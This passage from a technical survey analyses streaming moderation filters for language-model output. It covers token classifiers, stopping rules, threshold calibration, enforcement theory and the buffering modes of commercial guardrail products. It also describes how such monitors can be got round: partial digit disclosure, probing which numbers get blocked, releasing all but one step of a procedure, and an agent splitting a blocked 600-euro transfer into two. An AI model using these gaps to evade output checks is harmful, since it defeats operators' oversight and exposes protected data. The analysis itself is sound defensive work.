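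The Streaming Content Monitor stops a response at the $k$-th flagged token, whether or not the flagged tokens are consecutive. Raising $k$ increased the share of its alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful responses it caught from about 99% to 91%. Because the count never goes down, long safe responses are more likely to be stopped by mistake. If 1% of safe tokens were flagged independently, a limit of ten would almost never stop a safe 200-token answer, but it would stop a safe 1,000-token answer more than half the time. *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs* (Li and Xue, 2026) includes an option that avoids this by using a count that falls over time. Another option sets a higher threshold for the first tokens, because a model's opening reasoning often causes false alarms.

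Any rule that waits for several high scores can miss a short harmful answer. A one-token "Yes" may be dangerous, depending on the question, and no second token follows it. Lenin and colleagues therefore combine two conditions and stop if either holds:

$$s_t \ge 0.975 \quad \text{or} \quad \min(s_{t-1}, s_t) \ge 0.70.$$

The classifier can flag a response on a single token if it is nearly certain, or on two in a row if it is fairly confident. They point out that a rule that needs a long run of high scores can do well on public test sets because those sets contain few short harmful answers. Their own multilingual version requires three high scores in a row, so it can't catch an answer of one or two tokens.

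### Smoothing the scores and changing the loss

A filter can also average recent scores. Anthropic's newer system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, uses a sliding-window mean, and Li and Xue adopted it in their early experiments. If $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score before it is converted to a probability, the mean over a window of $M$ tokens is

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} z_{t-j}.$$

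With a window of 16 tokens, one raw score of 12 among fifteen scores of −4 gives a mean of −3, below a threshold of 0. But averaging delays detection. If the raw score jumps from −4 to 4 when the harm begins and stays there, the mean reaches 0 only at the eighth harmful token. Averaging also does little against errors that last as long as the window.

Smoothing works better if training takes it into account. The label $y$ usually applies to the whole response, and a loss that weights all tokens equally pushes every token of a harmful response towards a high score, even the harmless opening. The weighted loss in the newer system concentrates on the highest smoothed scores instead:

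$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}(\bar z_t, y), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{\bar z_i/\tau}}.$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The constant $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. With $\tau = 1$, a token with a smoothed score of 4 among nineteen tokens at 0 gets 74% of the weight, instead of the 5% it would get under equal weighting. In a harmful response, training mainly raises the scores that are already high and barely changes those in the harmless opening. In a safe response, it mainly lowers the highest scores, which would cause a false alarm.

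The first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper describes another option with a similar purpose, which is to train on the cumulative maximum. The loss at each token compares the label with the highest probability so far, $m_t = \max_{i \le t} p_i$, instead of the current probability $p_t$. This matches training to a filter that stays triggered once it fires. A false peak in a safe response is penalised at every later token, while one high score in a harmful response keeps the loss low for the rest of the response. However, the tokens before the harm are still labelled harmful, so training still pushes the classifier to raise its score early.

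Li and Xue compared several ways to turn token scores into one score for a finished response. The maximum did best, and the mean of the three highest scores came within 0.005 of its F1. The 90th percentile did badly on long responses, because a short harmful passage at the end hardly affects it. Their labels came from Qwen3Guard-Gen, so the comparison measures how well each method reproduces that classifier's verdicts, which may be wrong.

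### Calibrating the threshold

Whatever the rule for stopping, the operator can set its threshold from data so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. This takes a set of $n$ safe responses that played no part in training. The operator runs the classifier over each complete response and records its peak, the highest smoothed score it reaches. To limit false stops to a share $\alpha$ of safe responses, the operator sorts the peaks from lowest to highest and takes as the threshold the one at position

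$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The filter stops a response only if its score exceeds this threshold. With 999 safe responses and $\alpha = 1\%$, the threshold is the 990th peak.

The guarantee holds because, if a new safe response comes from the same source as the 999 others, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The filter stops the response only if its peak lands in the top ten, which has a probability of at most 1%. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. Because each response contributes only its peak, errors within a response may depend on one another in any way, and latching is already accounted for.

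**Conformal risk control**, or CRC, extends this idea from false stops to other kinds of loss. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on the $i$-th calibration response, between 0 and $B$. It might be the number of harmful tokens released before the filter stops, capped at 100. A higher threshold can only increase this loss. The operator chooses the highest $\theta$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\theta) + B\right) \le \alpha,$$

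and the expected loss on a new response is then at most $\alpha$. The extra $B$ allows for the worst possible result on the new response. With 499 harmful calibration responses, a cap of 100 tokens and a target of five, the average on the calibration set has to be at most about 4.8 tokens.

These guarantees require the new responses and the calibration responses to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about them. A new language model, a new group of users or longer answers can break this assumption. Attackers break it deliberately by looking for prompts that the calibration set doesn't represent. The labels must also be correct. If some calibration responses labeled "safe" are harmful, their high peak scores raise the threshold, and the filter misses more harmful responses.

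The limit also applies only on average. Suppose 5% of safe responses are about medicine, and the filter stops 16% of these but only 0.2% of the rest. The overall rate is just under 1%, so the guarantee holds, but a medical assistant using the same threshold would lose about one safe answer in six. With enough labelled responses, an operator can calibrate separately for each subject. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 safe responses per subject, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest peak among them.

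A limit on false stops doesn't guarantee that the filter catches any particular share of harmful responses, or that most of the responses it stops are harmful. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 95% of those and stops 1% of the safe ones, only about 9% of the responses it stops are harmful.

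## Cutting off, holding back and withdrawing text

When a check finds a violation, the filter can cut the response off, hold text back until more arrives, or try to withdraw text the reader has already seen. Even if every verdict is correct, these actions differ in which rules they can enforce.

Cutting off is enough for monotone rules such as Rule A but, by the theorem on immediate release, not for any others.

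### Suppressing text and putting it back

A filter that may delay text can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker model such a monitor as an **edit automaton** in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). At each step, the automaton looks at the program's next action and either inserts an action of its own choice into the output while the program's action waits, or suppresses the program's action, which removes it without any output.

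These two moves are enough to build the others. To accept an action, the automaton inserts a copy and then suppresses the original. To halt the program, it suppresses everything from then on. To delay actions, it suppresses and stores them, then inserts them later. In the meantime, the program runs as if the actions had taken place. Ligatti and colleagues compare this to a database that records a transaction's changes in a separate file and applies them only once the transaction is complete. A text filter uses its hold-back buffer in the same way.

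An edit automaton can enforce any **renewal property**, provided that the empty run satisfies the property and a program can decide which finite runs do. A property is a renewal property if an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. The automaton waits for the next acceptable prefix and then outputs everything up to that point. It eventually outputs the whole run unless acceptable prefixes stop occurring, in which case the output ends at the last one.

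All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that any program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor outputs nothing until the audit, then lets everything through.

A counterexample is the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program might open resource 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, and so on forever. It closes every resource, but at least one is always open after the start. No prefix except the empty one is acceptable, so the monitor would wait forever. An answer can have the same structure if the model cites a source for each dose only after stating the next dose.

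A model's response is finite, however, and Ligatti and colleagues note that every property is a renewal property when all runs are finite. An edit automaton can therefore enforce any rule on finite texts that a program can decide and that the empty text satisfies, including Rule B. In the answer with the late citations, the automaton holds back all the text from the first dose to the last citation.

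### How much text the filter must hold

A position in a response is an acceptable stopping point if the text up to that position meets the rule. The filter adds each new token to its buffer and releases the whole buffer whenever the response reaches an acceptable stopping point. When the response ends, the filter discards whatever is left in the buffer.

This filter is sound because the text shown to the reader always ends at an acceptable stopping point. It is also transparent, since an acceptable response ends at such a point and the filter therefore releases it in full.

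No sound and transparent filter that only delays or discards text can release it sooner than the filter above. If the text so far can still become acceptable, such a filter may later have to deliver all of it, so what the reader has now must be an unaltered beginning of that text. That beginning must also meet the rule, because the stream might end now. The reader can therefore have at most the text up to the latest acceptable stopping point, which the filter above has already released.

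Let $s_0 = 0 < s_1 < \dots < s_m$ be the acceptable stopping points of a response that meets the rule. Between two of them the buffer fills up, so it needs room for

$$N = \max_i\,(s_i - s_{i-1})$$

tokens, including the newest one. If $N$ is the largest such gap in any acceptable response, the filter never needs a bigger buffer. Once $N$ tokens have passed without an acceptable stopping point, no continuation can meet the rule, so the filter can cut the stream. With a smaller buffer, some acceptable response will fill it too early. The filter must then release text that breaks the rule or give up on the response.

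| Rule | Acceptable stopping points | Most text the filter holds |
|---|---|---|
| No patient's number (Rule A) | Every token before a violation | The newest token |
| A citation for every dose, due by the end of the sentence | Everywhere except between a dose and its citation | One sentence |
| A citation for every dose, at any distance (Rule B) | The same | Up to the whole response |
| Average tone of at least 6 out of 10 | Wherever the average so far is at least 6 | Six sentences, if they score 4, 4, 4, 4, 10 and 10 |
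| Any answer that isn't empty ends with a disclaimer | The end of the disclaimer | The whole response |

Under the second rule, a dose is uncited until its citation is complete, even mid-sentence. A filter that releases text at the ends of sentences, as SentGuard does, therefore never has to release an uncited dose.

The size of the buffer determines the delay. At 50 tokens per second, a model writes a 20-token sentence in 0.4 seconds, which a reader will hardly notice. A 600-token response takes 12 seconds, and under the disclaimer rule the reader sees none of it until it is finished.

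### Rules that the empty text breaks

Suppose the operator requires a disclaimer in every answer, even an empty one. If the model leaves it out, the filter discards the answer and the reader gets an empty text, which also breaks the rule. Ligatti and colleagues exclude such rules, partly because their automata can only react to an action, and a program may take none. They therefore worded the audit rule to apply only to programs that do something.

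A text filter usually receives a signal when the response ends, so it can react even to an empty response. To enforce the stricter rule, the filter has to insert a text that meets the rule, such as "I can't answer that. Ask a pharmacist if unsure." It holds back the full response, checks it, and sends the prepared text instead if the response fails. This method works for every rule that a program can decide and that at least one text meets. An application that expects JSON also needs a prepared text, such as `{"error": "blocked"}`, because an empty text is not valid JSON.

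Inserting text can also shorten the wait. A filter may release a prefix $u$ immediately if it has an ending $w$ ready that makes $uw$ meet the rule. For the disclaimer, it can stream every token as it arrives and add "Ask a pharmacist if unsure." at the end if the model hasn't written it. This removes the longest delay in the table.

Rule B has no such ending. The filter could add "[1]" after an uncited dose, but it can't check whether document 1 supports the dose. The operator could change the rule to accept the note "(no source given)" in place of a citation, since that note would be true of any uncited dose.

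An added ending protects the reader only if it reaches them. If the connection drops, a filter on the server can't send the ending, but a filter in the reader's own application can add it without a connection.

### Actions that cannot wait

A monitor can hold something back only if it is able to pass it on later. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, distinguish four kinds of action:

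- controllable actions, which the monitor can both block and insert, such as opening a file;
- suppressible actions, which it can only block, such as sending an email;
- insertable actions, which it can only add, such as a delay before a request;
- observable actions, which it can neither block nor add.

The monitor can wait for an acceptable stopping point only if it can control every action on the way there. It can control tokens while the filter holds them back from the screen, but it generally can't control an agent's emails and payments. An email gets a reply only if it is really sent, so, as Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send one, wait for the reply, see whether the program misuses it, and then undo the sending.

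Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, applies this to agents. A gate examines each proposed action before it takes effect, and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. Ray calls a gate effective if it is sound and transparent. An effective gate exists exactly when the policy is a safety property that some run meets and a program can decide which prefixes are still completable. Substitution doesn't give any more policies an effective gate, but it can make blocking less disruptive, for example when a harmless action can replace a forbidden one.

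The theorem sets the same limit for agents' actions that the earlier theorem sets for tokens released immediately. Ray's example of a policy beyond this limit is "every payment is later confirmed". When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to allow or block it before any confirmation arrives. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the gate can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it disrupts any run in which the agent would have confirmed. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the agent confirms it, but only if the agent can confirm a payment that hasn't happened yet.

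An operator can often make such a rule monotone by reversing the order and requiring confirmation before payment. Ray's main examples already have a suitable form. In them, an assistant that handles email and payments must never send personal data to an unapproved recipient, never exceed a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient, and send nothing once the user has revoked its access. To enforce the transfer limit, the gate stores a running total for each recipient and day. The rule on personal data needs a judgement about what an email contains, and the theorem assumes that such judgements are correct.

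Blocking also changes what the agent does next. If the gate blocks a transfer of 600 euros, the agent may try two transfers of 300 euros. Ray shows that error rates measured on runs without a gate may therefore be a poor predictor of how the gate performs in use.

In many agents, the model streams a tool call, such as `transfer(amount=4000, to="Lee")`, in several chunks, and the client software carries it out only once it is complete, so nothing irreversible happens before then. A filter can therefore act as an edit automaton within a call, holding back or changing its text, but across calls it can act only as a gate, letting each call through or stopping it.

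The filter should hold each call until it is complete. A transfer of 4,000 euros may be acceptable to the user's own savings account but not to a stranger, and in this call the recipient comes after the amount. If one response contains several calls, the filter can hold them all and check them together. It could then enforce the rule "every payment comes with a confirmation" within that response. But an agent often needs the result of one call before it can write the next, so the calls are spread over several responses and Ray's limit applies.

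A filter that cannot hold back the stream cannot stop a tool call before the client runs it. Kong's *Straiker Coding Agent Streaming* documents a plug-in that inspects coding agents' output while the stream passes through unchanged. Kong warns that the plug-in has this limit and recommends a buffered version for agents that work unattended.

### What a sound filter can still give away

Rule A forbids printing all nine digits of a patient's number. If the tokenizer gives each digit its own token, a cutting filter releases the first eight digits and withholds the ninth. The filter is sound, but a reader can find the full number in at most ten guesses.

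Someone who has the patient register may not need to guess. If the register holds $M$ random nine-digit numbers, the expected number of other patients whose numbers start with the same $k$ digits is about

$$\frac{M-1}{10^k}.$$

For a register of 5,000 patients, this gives:

| Digits released | Possible full numbers | Expected other patients with the same opening |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 5 |
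| 6 | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.00005 |

Six digits, which is what the reader gets when tokens hold three digits each, almost always identify one patient.

The operator can make the rule stricter or hold the text longer. A stricter rule might forbid the first four digits of any patient's number. This rule is monotone, so cutting off the response can enforce it, and the reader never gets more than three digits of a patient's number. But the 5,000 numbers start with so many different digits that the rule bans about 39% of all four-digit numbers, including years and doses.

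Holding the text longer avoids this. The automaton that searches for forbidden strings already tracks how many characters at the end of the text could begin a forbidden string, and the filter can hold back exactly that many. If the PIN is again 4417 and the text so far is "Ref 444", the last two characters could begin the PIN, so the filter shows "Ref 4" and holds "44". If "17" follows, the filter discards the PIN and the reader sees only "Ref 4". If "0" follows, the text no longer ends with the start of the PIN, and the filter releases "440".

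With 5,000 patients, nearly every three-digit number is the start of some patient's number, so the filter holds most doses until the next token. Ordinary words pass without delay. If the response ends on "412905", a transparent filter has to release those six digits, because Rule A allows them. An operator who objects to releasing them needs a stricter rule.

Even if a filter holds back all nine digits, a user can find out which numbers belong to patients by asking the model to repeat a list of numbers, one per conversation, and seeing which ones the filter blocks. To prevent this, the filter would have to block every nine-digit number, whether or not it is in the patient register.

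Partial disclosure is harder to control when a rule concerns meaning. If the rule is "never give complete instructions for making a poison", a filter can release seven of eight steps without breaking the rule, but the reader may guess the last step or get it from another source. The operator has to forbid any step that helps substantially, or hold back the whole procedure until the filter can identify its purpose.

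### Withdrawing text already on display

Some applications show text immediately and remove it if a check later finds a violation. Removal is not sound for any rule that a response could break, because the reader has already received the text. It can still reduce the harm, since the reader may not have reached the passage yet and anyone who opens the conversation later will not see it.

The later a filter flags a violation, the more of the text the reader sees. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes an asynchronous filter for its Azure cloud service that shows tokens immediately and guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. If the model writes 200 characters per second, the signal can take up to five seconds. In that time, a person who reads four words per second reads about 20 words, while a program that receives the stream gets all 1,000 characters.

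In one of Microsoft's sample streams, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The model starts to answer, and the filter then flags protected material in a 991-character passage that the service has already sent. Microsoft recommends that applications redact such text themselves. It also warns that its copyright commitment to customers may not cover material flagged only after it has been sent.

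The verdict can also come after the entire response. Portkey, which offers a gateway between applications and models, sends the result of its output checks in one extra chunk after the stream ends, and the client then decides what to do.

Withdrawal can enforce a rule about what remains on record. Suppose a hospital lets its staff read drafts with uncited doses but forbids saving those doses in a patient's file. An application that deletes uncited doses before it saves the text enforces this rule fully. For this rule the file is the recipient, so text is released when it is saved and is still in the buffer while it is only on screen.

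### Streaming modes in current products

The documentation of current filters shows how much text each one holds back and when it releases that text. The discussion below assumes that the checks make no mistakes.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, the filter described earlier with 200-token chunks and a 50-token overlap, has a setting called `stream_first`. It is on by default, so the filter sends each chunk to the reader before checking it, and ends the stream with an error message if the check fails. If the operator turns the setting off, the filter checks each chunk before sending it. NVIDIA's suggested configuration for maximum safety turns it off and uses 300-token chunks with a 75-token overlap. Its low-latency configuration leaves it on but uses 50-token chunks, so less text reaches the reader before each check finishes.

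NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as hallucination detection, and warns that 128-token chunks may miss violations that span chunks. The post claims that checking chunk by chunk keeps unsafe content from being exposed, which is true only if each chunk is checked before it is sent to the user. It also acknowledges that objectionable text may already have reached the user, and leaves the calling application to handle that.

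If NeMo Guardrails checks text before sending it and uses the default sizes, it can enforce a monotone rule whose violations all fit within 51 tokens. It is unsuitable for Rule B because it decides at every 200th token, whether or not that is an acceptable stopping point. For example, an acceptable 1,000-token answer might contain ten doses, each cited in the form "400 mg. [1]". Each dose is uncited after the tokens " mg", ".", " [" and "1", so 40 of the 1,000 positions are unacceptable. The filter has to decide at four positions before the end. Stopping at any uncited dose would wrongly stop about 15% of such answers, but letting uncited doses through would make the filter unsound.

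Microsoft's default mode on Azure also collects text in a buffer and checks it before release, except when the filtering system fails. It can enforce monotone rules whose violations show up in the text it checks. The asynchronous mode doesn't hold text back, so it can only report violations and limit how much violating text reaches the user.

By default, OpenAI's Guardrails software doesn't stream. It holds back the whole response until every check has finished, so it can enforce any rule that can be checked on the finished text. If the developer turns streaming on, the reader sees the output while the checks are still running, and may see text that breaks any of the output rules before a check catches it. The checks on the prompt still run first, so they can block a forbidden request before any text appears.

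In Guardrails AI's software, each check sets its own amount of context, and the default is a full sentence, according to Guardrails AI's *Streaming*. A check can also use a paragraph or the entire output, as Chen explains. This comes closest to the buffer derived above, because the amount of text can be set to suit each rule. A check with one sentence of context can enforce a rule that a citation must appear by the end of the sentence, while Rule B needs the entire output. An application that runs both checks has to wait for the slower one before it can show fully checked text. The library also lists which ranges of the output have failed so far. A developer who displays text before the checks have run can use this list to withdraw failed passages, but not to prevent them from being shown.

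Cisco's DefenseClaw passes traffic between an application and a model. Its default mode, "observe", only records violations, and operators must switch to "action" mode to block them. In action mode, it treats text and tool calls differently. It holds the first 1,024 bytes of text, checks them and releases them. It then passes chunks on as they arrive and scans again whenever the text has grown by at least 500 characters, according to Cisco's *Events and streaming*.

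A patient's number early in one of these stretches can therefore reach the reader before the next scan. Scans during the stream use only fixed patterns, because Cisco considers a language model too slow to judge every chunk. A final inspection covers the complete text, but most of a long answer has already gone out by then. DefenseClaw holds tool calls until it has inspected them at the end of the stream, so it can enforce rules on them that it cannot enforce on the text in the same response.

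The same detector can support different rules in different modes. The default mode of AWS holds too little text for its relevance check, as described earlier. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes how LiteLLM, another gateway, applies the AWS filters. LiteLLM withholds every chunk until the complete response has passed a single scan, then sends it all at once. To avoid this delay, the operator can choose an audit mode that streams the text immediately and scans it once at the end.

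The table compares the modes for a 600-token response at 50 tokens per second, with four characters per token. The waiting times don't include how long the checks take.

| Product and mode | What the reader may see before a verdict | Output rules it can enforce soundly | Wait before the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, text first (default) | Up to 200 tokens | None | 4 seconds at most |
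| NeMo Guardrails, check first | Nothing | Monotone rules with violations of up to 51 tokens | 4 seconds |
| Azure, default | Nothing | Monotone rules with violations visible in the checked text | One buffer |
| Azure, asynchronous | About 1,000 characters | None | None |
| OpenAI Guardrails, default | Nothing | Any rule that a check can decide | 12 seconds |
| OpenAI Guardrails, streaming | Everything until a check reports | None | None |
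| Guardrails AI, one sentence, showing only checked text | Nothing | Rules that each sentence meets or breaks by itself | 0.4 seconds for 20 tokens |
| DefenseClaw, text in action mode | About 500 characters after the first 1,024 bytes | Fixed patterns, within the first 1,024 bytes only | 5 seconds |
| DefenseClaw, tool calls in action mode | Nothing | Rules on the calls in one response | 12 seconds |
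| LiteLLM, default | Nothing | Any rule that a check can decide | 12 seconds |
| LiteLLM, audit mode | Everything | None | None |

An application can also add its own buffer to a mode that has none. Azure's asynchronous filter regularly reports `check_offset`, a position that never moves backwards and up to which the text has been fully checked. The application can display only the text before that position, then show the rest once the stream has ended and the last report is clear. The reader then waits for the checks again, but the developer decides how much text to hold back. A medical assistant could show its greeting at once and hold everything from the first number onwards.
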